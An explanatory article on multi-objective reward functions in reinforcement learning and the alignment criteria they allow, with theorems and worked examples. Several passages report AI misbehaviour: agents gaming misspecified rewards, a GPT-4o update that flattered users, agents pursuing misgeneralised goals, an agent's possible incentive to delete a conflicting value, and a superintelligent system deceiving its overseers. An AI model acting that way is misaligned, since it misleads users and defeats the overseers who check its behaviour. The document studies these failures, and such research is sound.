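# Alignment criteria for reward functions made of several terms

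## What is a reward made of several terms?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is usually a single number, even when its designers care about several things, such as finishing a job, keeping bystanders safe and avoiding damage. A reward made of several terms instead gives the agent a list with a separate number for each concern, perhaps one for task success and one for safety. The designer then has to decide how the whole list should guide the agent's behaviour. These rewards interest researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, because researchers can ask more detailed questions about an agent's behaviour with a list than with a single total.

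### Rewards, returns and policies

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent is in some state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a reward. The agent chooses according to a policy, which gives each action a probability in every state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Expected return is a single number, so for any two policies, either one ranks higher or they tie.

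The multi-objective version changes one component. In the definition that Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give, the reward function produces a vector of $d \geq 2$ numbers, one per objective. Each of these numbers is a reward term, and the list of them for one step is the reward vector. The expected return of a policy π is then a vector too:

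$$\mathbf{V}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \dots\right]$$

where $\mathbf{r}_1$ is the reward vector that follows the agent's first action, $\mathbf{r}_2$ the one that follows its second, and so on.

Vectors do not line up from worst to best as numbers do. Take three policies for an imaginary agent, with the return each one earns per episode on a task term and on a safety term, where higher is better on both:

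| Policy | Task return | Safety return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

Policy A does better than B on the task but worse on safety, and every other pair in the table has the same kind of trade-off. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every term and strictly better on at least one. For example, B would dominate a policy with returns of (3, 4). A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, so A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal if they are the only choices.

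To pick one, somebody has to add information about what matters more. A scalarisation is any rule that turns a vector into one number. The most common is the weighted sum, which multiplies each term by a positive weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes that fixing the weights in advance turns the problem into an ordinary single-objective one. Whether the vector then adds anything to the scalar is disputed.

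Engineers often scalarise without writing the vector down. Hayes and colleagues use the example of a water reservoir with a power plant. The engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a positive reward for the power produced and a negative reward for every step in which farmers go short of water, then trains the agent and changes the numbers if its behaviour is unsatisfactory. Among their criticisms of this routine are that the engineer sees only the few weightings tried, so the accepted policy may be far from the best available, and that the engineer ends up settling a trade-off between floods and harvests that a government should decide. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of how to engage a wet clutch both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used a single reward that covered both aims implicitly, and got acceptable results. The later one compared several scalarisations and found better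 policies.

### How a language model gets its reward

A chatbot fits the same scheme. The prompt is the state, the model's answer is the action and the language model itself is the policy. Unlike a game, a conversation has no built-in score, so developers have to create the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists three sources for it: human annotations, labels from other AI systems, and programs that check answers automatically, which is possible for much of mathematics and code. Developers usually use the first two to train a second model, called a reward model. Judges, human or AI, compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model is trained to give the preferred answers higher scores. It can then score new answers without further help from the judges.

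OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. The company starts with a model pre-trained on text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes responses to prompts, OpenAI rates them using reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. With these signals, OpenAI tries to account for, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published specification of model behaviour, and whether users like it. The reward for this commercial chatbot therefore already had several terms, and OpenAI says the relative weighting of the signals shapes the model's final behaviour.

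### Where the question comes from

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, started from ethical, legal and safety-engineering frameworks that others had proposed for keeping AI beneficial. All of these required a decision-maker to consider several factors that might conflict. They showed that utility functions, which give outcomes numerical scores, can represent such frameworks. They objected to the usual next step, maximum expected utility, in which the agent takes the action with the highest expected score on a single scale. They proposed instead to keep the utilities as a vector and select actions by a non-linear rule, meaning a rule other than a weighted sum. For example, a rule could reject every action below some minimum of safety, however much work the action would get done. They claimed that this would overcome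 many of the problems of the single scale. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported a growing amount of research that applied such methods to various aspects of alignment.

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, a team that came out of AI Safety Camp, made their case for multi-objective reinforcement learning in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*. They compared it with low-impact reinforcement learning, in which an agent has a primary objective, such as making a profit, and a safety objective that penalises side effects on everything else. They wanted to extend this pattern to a wide range of objectives that would limit one another.

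They gave three main reasons. The first is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An agent that maximises human happiness alone might confine people in pleasant conditions, but confinement scores badly if human autonomy is also an objective. The second is a parallel with people and their institutions. Organisms have many needs, moral systems recognise many values and legal systems serve many ends, and the authors doubted that a phrase like "human preferences" refers to any one thing that a machine could maximise. The third is that an agent with one broad final goal would probably develop several subordinate goals in pursuing it, so research on explicit vectors would help explain how such an agent trades those goals off against each other.

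These reasons are not equally strong. Only the argument from Goodhart's law gives grounds to expect a safer agent, and it holds only if the designers identify all of the fundamental objectives that people care about, a demanding condition that the authors state themselves. Human values are plausibly plural, but that does not mean a machine must store them as separate numbers. The point about subordinate goals is a reason to study multi-objective agents but has little bearing on whether to build them.

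Smith and colleagues also identified several risks. The number of ways objectives can combine grows exponentially with the number of objectives, so an agent with many objectives may be harder to predict than an agent with one. If two values conflict sharply, the agent may have an incentive to alter or delete one of them, because it would then score higher on the rest. The terms also need a common scale. If task reward runs into the thousands and safety runs from 0 to 1, weighting them equally amounts to ignoring safety. Smith and colleagues left open whether an agent with enough objectives and sufficiently cautious settings might never act. They thought this inaction might be useful as a signal to ask a human.

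One commenter on the essay made a more general point about mainstream machine-learning research, which treats the reward function as a black box and looks for algorithms that can maximise whatever it contains. This approach considers only how much reward the agent collected. If the reward is treated as a vector instead, the commenter wrote, one can define additional criteria for whether the system is aligned. For instance, one might require that an agent never increase task success by reducing safety. That requirement can't be expressed in terms of the total reward alone.

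### Four ways to go wrong

A criterion of this kind can be no better than the terms it refers to. A reward with several terms can lack a term that matters, measure a term badly or combine sound terms by the wrong rule. The reward can also be correct while the trained agent pursues something else. It is useful to distinguish these four problems because they need different repairs.

Most of the experimental evidence here on faulty terms and weights comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: highway traffic, pandemic policy, an Atari game and insulin dosing. They trained agents on each faulty reward, scored them on the true one, and varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of the neural network.

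The pandemic simulation shows what can happen when a reward omits a term. The agent tightens or loosens social-distancing rules, and the true reward balances public health, the economy and political cost. One faulty reward omitted political cost. Larger networks trained on it learned to impose restrictions early, while intensive-care wards still had few patients, which kept both illness and the average severity of the restrictions low. This policy did very well on health and the economy, but it did worse on the true reward than the policies of smaller networks, because strict rules without a visible outbreak have a high political cost. Reporting the health and economy terms separately would not have revealed the problem, because both looked fine.

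In one example of a badly measured term, Pan and colleagues replaced commute time with average speed, a seemingly equivalent measure, in a simulation where cars join a highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge the cars they controlled, which slightly slowed the other cars. Larger networks permanently stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but average commute time got much worse because some passengers never arrived.

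Language models are exposed to the same fault wherever a reward model supplies a term, since developers estimate that model from a finite set of judgements. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple way to picture the error. The learned reward $r$ for an answer is a mixture,

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

where $q$ is the true acceptability of the answer, $s$ is some feature that the judges happened to reward although it does not make an answer acceptable, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, says how much of the score is genuine. Training pushes towards answers with a high $r$, and some of them will owe their score to $s$. The paper includes a small worked example in which training on a reward that looked predictive lowers the share of acceptable answers.

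The combining rule can be wrong even when every term is present and accurate. In the traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues found that too small a penalty on lane changes lowered the true reward, but too small a penalty on acceleration did not. In their summary of results, the true reward fell for one of the four rewards with wrong weights and for four of the five that measured the wrong quantities or monitored only part of the road. This hints that what the terms measure matters more than their exact weights, but the researchers chose the nine cases by hand, and larger errors in the weights might have done more harm. One of the apparently harmless weightings, in the Atari game, did reduce the true reward after long enough training.

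Two of the faults occurred together in a real product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to roll the update back three days later. The update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes made at the same time weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was a failure of combination, since each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The new term was also a flawed measure, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one.

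The remaining fault is that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game that gave 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging enemies and obstacles as competently as before. Going right had earned as many points in training as going for the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

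Another of their games is more relevant to reward terms. The agent needed keys to open chests, but was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, which made keys valuable. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. It behaved as if its reward included a term for keys, though the reward had no such term.

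More varied training helped these agents, though no edit to the reward vector would have fixed them. The agent went for the coin far more often once as few as 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. Punishing mistakes after the fact does not necessarily help. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent rewarded for visiting spheres in the correct order kept following a partner that visited them in the wrong order, even though it received negative reward for each mistake. A developer may also specify the goal imperfectly and then get an agent that has learned even that goal wrongly, a combination that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes as entirely possible.

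## Is a reward vector more than a single number in disguise?

An agent must eventually choose one action, and the rule it uses to compare its reward terms could perhaps have been the reward from the start. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton defended using a single number, or scalar, as the reward. They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise this reward. They wrote that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they regarded multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions do not usually generalise.

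Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that vector rewards are the more general case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. A method that handles vectors therefore also handles scalars, but a method for scalars does not necessarily handle vectors. They accepted that a scalar reward might be enough for some abilities, such as imitation, but argued that some ways of ranking outcomes do not fit into a weighted sum, and that an agent that sees only a total adapts poorly when priorities change. They also thought the approach dangerous. Silver and his co-authors had imagined an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects and learns to use tools, persuade people and build a corporation to get more pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues noted that this closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine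 enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

Part of the reply extends a comparison with living things that Smith and colleagues also made. Vamplew and colleagues found no brain chemical or brain region that plausibly adds up an animal's drives on a fixed scale. This supports their case less than it seems to, because on the paper's own account evolution optimises for reproductive fitness alone, yet it produced creatures with many drives. That fits the view that one simple criterion can give rise to complex abilities. Vamplew and colleagues answer that an artificial agent would have to modify its own internal structure to develop such drives, and that it is more practical for designers to build the separate terms in. This is a sensible point about engineering, but it does not show that there is anything a scalar reward cannot do.

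### The objection from S(V)

A commenter on the essay by Smith and colleagues argued that if a designer computes a vector of values V and combines its entries with a scalarisation function S, the agent is doing ordinary reinforcement learning with the objective S(V). The commenter still liked vectors because a person can inspect V and can change S while the agent is running, advantages that no single objective offers, however elaborate. The commenter thought that brains do something like changing S. For example, a plan that involves eating gains points when the animal is hungry and loses points when it is nauseous.

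One of the essay's authors largely agreed and called the remaining disagreement semantic. But he added that their agents learn a separate value for each term and combine the values only when selecting an action, so he would not describe them as having one complicated objective.

If S is a weighted sum, the designer can combine the terms at every step and add up the results, or add up each term over the episode and combine the totals, and get the same number. Under any other rule, the two methods can give different numbers. The objection is therefore decisive when the designer always combines the terms with fixed weights, but it doesn't settle the matter for other rules.

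### What a weighted sum cannot choose

The three policies introduced earlier, A, B and C, have task and safety returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Let $w$ be the weight on the task and $1-w$ the weight on safety. The weighted sums are

$$A: 10w \qquad B: 4 \qquad C: 10(1-w)$$

B beats A only if $w$ is below 0.4, and beats C only if $w$ is above 0.6. No weight meets both conditions, so B never has the highest weighted sum, even though it is Pareto-optimal. At equal weights, for example, A and C both score 5 and B scores 4. If B earned 6 on each term, it would score highest at every weight between 0.4 and 0.6. B can outscore both A and C only if it lies above the straight line that joins them on a graph of the two returns. Vamplew and colleagues describe the same limit, saying that no linear weighting favours solutions in concave regions of the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs.

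A different rule, maximising the smaller of the two returns, picks B, because B scores 4 while A and C score 0. This holds only for deterministic policies, since an agent that tossed a coin between A and C would average 5 on both terms.

A defender of the S(V) objection can accept all of this and let S be the minimum, which also returns a single number. But standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and the minimum of two whole-episode returns generally can't be broken up into rewards of that kind.

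Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each of which earns one point on either the task or safety. The smaller of the two totals is highest, at 5, when the agent splits its steps evenly. Rewarding each step with the minimum of its reward vector would be useless, because every step leaves one term at zero. The designer could instead reward each increase in the smaller running total, and these rewards would add up to the right amount. But a safety point would then be worth 1 when safety lags behind and 0 otherwise, so the reward would depend on what the agent had done before. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a similar choice to explain that a Markov reward always has some best policy that ignores the past, whereas maximizing the smaller total may require one that takes the past into account.

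Adding memory fixes this. If the state includes both running totals, the reward again depends only on the current state and action. But this increases the number of states, because every situation the agent can face now has many versions, one for each pair of totals.

### What the axioms of preference imply

Decision theorists asked long before reinforcement learning existed when a single number can stand for a person's preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947). They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and four axioms:

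- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, likes p at least as much as r.
- Independence: someone who prefers p to q also prefers a coin toss between p and r to the same toss between q and r, however biased the coin.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

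Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function $u$ assigns a number to each outcome such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected $u$. The theorem does not limit how many things the person cares about, so a critic of scalars must either reject an axiom or object to something other than what a scalar can represent.

Safety researchers have most reason to question the continuity axiom. It implies that for any disaster there is some probability small enough to be worth accepting for a better ordinary outcome. Melvin Hausner showed in *Multidimensional Utilities* (1954) that if preferences satisfy the other three axioms, expected utility still represents them, but the utility of an outcome may have to be a vector. These vectors are compared lexicographically, so the first entry decides, the second counts only when the first entries tie, and so on.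 This is therefore the only alternative to a single number for people who keep the other three axioms.

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries the vector needs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a condition under which the answer is two. They introduce one critically unsafe outcome, $o^{\dagger}$, and an axiom that they call Safety First. For all lotteries $p$ and $q$ that contain only safe outcomes, and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

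$$\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \prec q$$

where $\prec$ means "is worse than". A one-in-a-billion chance of the catastrophe, with the best possible result otherwise, is worse than the dullest safe outcome. The axiom contradicts continuity directly. Take a safe $p$ that is better than a safe $q$. A mixture of $p$ and $o^{\dagger}$ is worse than $q$ as long as it contains any $o^{\dagger}$ at all, and better than $q$ once it contains none, so it never passes through a point of indifference.

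From there the proof is short. Write any lottery as $[\alpha, p]$, where $\alpha$ is the probability of avoiding the catastrophe and $p$ is the lottery over safe outcomes that the person faces in that case. To compare $[\alpha, p]$ with $[\beta, q]$, remove the chance of catastrophe that both share, which independence permits. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, what remains on the first side is safe, while the second still contains some $o^{\dagger}$, so by Safety First the first is better. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, only $p$ and $q$ remain and they decide the matter. Shakerinava and colleagues then assign the catastrophe the utility $(-1, 0)$ and each safe outcome the utility $(0, u')$, where $u'$ is an ordinary scalar utility. The expected utility of $[\alpha, p]$ is

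$$\left(\alpha - 1,\; \alpha\, u'(p)\right)$$

and comparing these pairs lexicographically gives exactly the ranking just derived. They also extend the result to sequences of events, on the further assumption that what has already happened does not change how the agent ranks what may come next.

The mathematics is sound, but it describes an extreme preference. If every action carries some risk of catastrophe and no two risks are exactly equal, an agent with this preference would never use the second entry. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

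They contrast their model with the constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises one expected return subject to limits on others. The two look alike because both prevent high task reward from making up for poor safety, but constraints also break independence. Suppose the agent must average at least 4 on safety and maximises task reward among the policies that do. It prefers B to A because A falls below the safety minimum. If each is mixed half and half with C, the mixture with A averages 5 on each term, and the mixture with B averages 2 on the task and 7 on safety. Both mixtures meet the minimum, so the agent now prefers the one with A.

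In a constrained MDP, the best policy may need to randomise, and the best policy that ignores the past may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic MDP, by contrast, always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. To find it, one keeps only the actions that are best for the first term in each state, maximises the second term using those actions, and continues down the list. Their proof assumes that every term is discounted, but the catastrophe term in their own Safety First model has a multiplier of exactly 1, so that case needs a separate argument.

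### What a Markov reward can express

A utility function over outcomes does not by itself provide a reward at every step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out what else is needed. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues treated a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of an agent's observations and actions.

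The four classical axioms alone already yield a reward of a sort. The designer can pay the agent, after each step, the amount by which that step changed the utility of the whole history. This is the same trick as paying for each rise in the running minimum, and it has the same drawback, because computing the payment may take complete memory of the past. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. If the same step $t$ precedes two different histories, it may scale the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, but it may not change the preference in any other way. The five axioms hold if and only if utility has the form

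$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the step $t$ followed by the history $h$. That is a discounted sum of Markov rewards, with a discount that can vary from step to step.

The minimum rule fails the fifth axiom. A history with one safety point and a history with one task point both have a minimum of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. Adding a step that earns a task point to the start of each raises the first minimum to 1 and leaves the second at 0. The agent now prefers the first history, and no factor $\gamma$ turns indifference into a preference. Memory solves this problem, but it does not help if the designer wants to maximise the smaller of the two average returns across many episodes, or to enforce a floor on an average. Those rankings violate independence, so no reward reproduces them, however much of the past it uses.

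Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from behaviour. They let a designer name the set of acceptable policies and asked whether some Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. For some tasks, no such reward exists. One example is a grid in which the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another has two actions and two states that alternate whatever the agent does, and the acceptable policies are the two that use a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable policies optimal. The unacceptable policies together use the same four state-action pairs as the acceptable ones, so their returns add up to the same total. Since neither can exceed the optimum, both must reach it.

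These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings of small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward when one exists and reports when none does.

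Two reward terms with floors are enough to separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones in the example with alternating states. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives the second action a reward of 1 on one term and −1 on the other, with a discount factor of 0.9, and sets floors of 2 and −8. An agent that never uses the second action earns 0 on both terms and misses the first floor. One that always uses it earns 10 and −10 and misses the second. The acceptable policies earn roughly 5 and −5 and pass both. Miura proves that enough terms with floors can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an unacceptable one does. But the proof may use one term for every unacceptable policy, so it does not show that anyone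 could write down a suitable vector for a large task.

The most general result is by Skalse and Abate, who consider any rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on several terms. They prove that a Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if a weighted sum of the terms gives the same ranking. A policy's return on any Markov reward is the sum, over state-action pairs, of each pair's reward multiplied by how often the policy visits it, so the return is linear in the visit frequencies. If a scalar return depends on a policy only through its returns on the separate terms, and all of these are linear in the same visit frequencies, the scalar must be a linear combination of the terms. The minimum, the lexicographic order and rules with floors therefore have no Markov equivalent, except in degenerate cases such as a minimum in which the same term is always the smallest. The economist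 John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining individuals' preferences into a group's.

The theorem concerns the whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate note that for any single deterministic policy that ignores the past, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. A designer who already knew that B was the right policy could reward the agent for acting as B does. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. That is a good reason, but a result about the full ranking is less damaging to scalar rewards than a summary might suggest.

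Skalse and Abate also tested the claim by Silver and his co-authors that a scalar can represent attitudes to risk. A cautious designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Decision theory represents this caution with a utility function in which each additional unit of return counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no new Markov reward can transform the returns of an old one in this way across all conceivable sequences of states and actions. A new reward can keep the order of the returns only by multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant. An exception is an environment shaped like a tree, where the agent never returns to an earlier state and each state therefore records the past.

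Instructions such as "always be able to return to the start" also cause trouble, because they concern what the agent could do, and which states satisfy them depends on how the environment works. Skalse and Abate show that a designer can write a suitable Markov reward for each known environment, but no single reward that works in all of them. Splitting the reward into several ordinary terms does not obviously help, because each term also depends only on states and actions.

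### When a large weight is enough

Engineers often approximate "safety first" by giving safety a very large weight. If the agent chooses among a finite number of policies, a large enough weight reproduces the lexicographic order exactly. Let $M$ be the largest difference in task return between any two policies, and $\delta$ the smallest non-zero difference in safety return. With a weight of 1 on the task, any safety weight $W > M/\delta$ is large enough, because even the smallest gain in safety then outweighs the largest possible loss on the task. For A, B and C, $M$ is 10 and $\delta$ is 4, so any $W$ above 2.5 ranks C first, B second and A last.

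If the agent may also randomise, $\delta$ falls to zero, because one mixture can be safer than another by an arbitrarily small amount. No finite weight then reproduces the whole order of policies, and Skalse and Abate's theorem requires the whole order. A large enough $W$ still preserves the top choice, selecting a policy that is lexicographically best, because a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies that ignore the past, and at least one of them maximises any given weighted sum.

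Even the top choice can be lost when the agent has a continuous range of options. Imagine a dial that the agent can set to any $x$ from 0 to 1, which yields $x$ units of task return and a catastrophe with probability $x^2$. The lexicographic choice is $x = 0$. With a penalty of weight $W$, the agent maximises

$$x - W x^2$$

and for any $W$ above one half the best setting is $x = 1/(2W)$. A weight of 50 gives 0.01 and a weight of 5,000 gives 0.0001. The risk becomes tiny but never reaches zero. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the same thing with an agent that travels to a target past an unsafe region. Under a penalty it cuts through part of the region to save distance, whereas under a lexicographic objective, or a constraint that allows no risk at all, it goes round.

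For most engineering purposes a risk that small would be acceptable, so a large weight is a good substitute. Choosing the weight beforehand is harder, because it depends on $M$ and $\delta$, which vary with the environment as well as the designer's values. A weight that is safe in one setting may therefore be too small in another.

### Representing, learning and overseeing

The theorems concern what a reward can represent. Whether an agent can learn from that reward and whether overseers can see what the agent is doing are separate questions, but the arguments for vectors often conflate the three.

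A reward that exists in principle may be hard to learn from. Abel and colleagues focused on Markov rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length that a reward defined over whole histories may be an unreasonable target for learning. Keeping the terms separate can avoid this problem. Skalse and Abate suggest that if a smooth function of the expected returns, such as a softened minimum, describes the designer's preference, the agent can estimate each return separately and adjust its policy to increase the function's value. They sketched this approach but did not test it.

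Separate terms also help when priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent that has learned how its actions affect each term can adopt new weights almost at once, whereas an agent that has seen only a total has no basis for adapting. The commenter hopes to change S while the agent runs, which depends on this kind of learning. If training used one fixed combination of terms, the agent may have no good policy ready for any other, even if the developers recorded every term.

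Developers can log each term while they train the agent on the sum, so overseers can inspect V even if a scalar could express the agent's decision rule. Vamplew and colleagues want overseers to use this information in a cycle of review and adjustment. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory. The system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, product damage and production. It could defer to a responsible person or shut down safely, but if the parrot flew straight into the production line, it would have to act at once and report the trade-off for later review. With separate terms, the report could state which trade-off the system made and what would have happened under another. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent system might be motivated and highly able to deceive its overseers, or might reason in ways too complex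 for people to follow.

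## What can "aligned" mean once the terms are separate?

With a single reward, the natural test of a policy is its expected return. A reward vector allows several tests, which often give different results. Let $V_i(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy π on term $i$, where higher is better on every term. The table applies seven criteria to the policies A, B and C, whose task and safety returns are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Suppose for now that the agent must commit to one of the three.

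| Criterion | What it requires of a policy π | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimality | No available policy does at least as well on every term and better on one | All three qualify |
| Floor | $V_i(\pi) \geq c_i$ on each protected term, then the highest return on the rest | B, with a safety floor of 3 |
| Lexicographic priority | The highest $V_1(\pi)$, then the highest $V_2(\pi)$ among policies that tie, and so on | C, with safety first |
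| Maximin | The highest $\min_i V_i(\pi)$ | B |
| Capped terms | The highest $\sum_i \min(V_i(\pi), c_i)$ | B, with both caps at 4 |
| No term made worse | $V_i(\pi) \geq V_i(\pi_0)$ on every term, where $\pi_0$ is the policy before training | B, if $\pi_0$ earned (2, 2) |
| Changed weights | Little loss of weighted return, whatever the weights | B has the smallest worst-case loss |

### Waste, floors and priorities

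If a policy is not Pareto-optimal, the agent could have been safer without doing less of the task, or done more of the task without being less safe. The criterion rules out little else. Policy A has no safety at all and is still Pareto-optimal, because no other policy does as well on the task.

Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal also depends on which other policies are available. If the agent may randomise, the coin toss between A and C averages (5, 5), so B is no longer Pareto-optimal. Alternating between actions can have the same effect. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, adapt an example with one state and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the agent must repeat one action for ever, each of the three choices is Pareto-optimal. But if the discount factor is above 0.5, an agent that alternates between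 the first two actions does better on both terms than one that always takes the third.

A floor addresses a more serious fault, in which success on one term offsets an unacceptable result on another. As Roijers and colleagues describe such constraints, any policy that misses one is inferior to any policy that meets them all, however well it does otherwise. With a safety floor of 3, A fails and B beats C on the task. Choosing the number is difficult. A floor of 0 would let A win, and a floor of 5 would leave only C. A floor of 11 would reject all three policies and provide no way to tell which is the least bad.

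Lexicographic priority requires no such number. It rules out any sacrifice of a more important term, however small, for a less important one. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer can put safety first without knowing how much safety the environment allows. The terms do not need a common unit either. *Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation* (2026) ranks allocations first by continuity of care, then by overtime, then by compatibility, so nobody has to decide how much overtime a break in continuity is worth.

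The main weakness of strict priority, which Safety First shares, is that the second term counts only when two policies tie exactly on the first. A fourth policy that earned 1,000 on the task and 9.999 on safety would still lose to C, which achieves nothing on the task. Exact ties are rare because expected returns are averages of many numbers, so the task term will seldom affect the choice. *Multi-objective optimization* (2022) makes the same point about choosing records from a database, where the remaining criteria contribute nothing if one record is better than all others on the top criterion. Ties are more common when the top term is coarse. If it counts broken safety rules, for instance, many policies may break none, and the choice among them then depends on the next term.

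Continuous returns also affect the objection that a vector agent merely maximises some function S(V). *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) explains why no function S can represent a lexicographic order over all vectors of real numbers. Distinguishing the values of the first term would take up the entire range of S, leaving no numbers for differences in the second.

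A common remedy is to treat small differences as ties. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) mentions a tolerance of 0.01 for objectives that run from 0 to 1. But a tolerance can make the ranking circular if the designer compares policies two at a time. Suppose three policies have task and safety returns of (0, 10), (5, 9.2) and (10, 8.4), and the tolerance on safety is 1. The second beats the first because they tie on safety and its task return is higher. The third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third because its safety return is 1.6 higher, which is more than the tolerance.

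Skalse and colleagues avoid the circle by measuring from the best available policy. Starting with the set $\Pi_0$ of all policies, they keep at each stage

$$\Pi_i = \left\{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : V_i(\pi) \geq \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} V_i(\pi') - \epsilon_i \right\}$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the tolerance for term $i$. In the example, this keeps the policies with safety returns of 10 and 9.2 and then selects the second for its task return. The result still depends on the alternatives. If the first policy became unavailable, the best safety return would be 9.2, the third policy would come within the tolerance, and the agent would switch to it.

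Another remedy is to cap the top term before ranking. If safety above 4 counts as 4, B and C tie on safety and B wins on the task. This is called thresholded lexicographic ordering, and Tercan and Prabhu (2024) study how to train agents for it in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. Capping safety at 4 gives the same result as a floor of 4 when some policy reaches 4. When none does, the cap still selects the safest policy, whereas a floor would reject them all.

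### Balance, and having enough

Maximin tests for neglect, where an agent does well overall because it has given up on one term. It compares the terms with each other, so they need a common scale. A policy that earns (5, 3) beats one that earns (2, 6) because its worst term is higher. If the designers measure safety, the second term, in units three times as large, the same policies earn (5, 1) and (2, 2), and the second policy wins. Changing the units cannot affect a lexicographic order, and it does not affect a floor if the designers convert the floor too.

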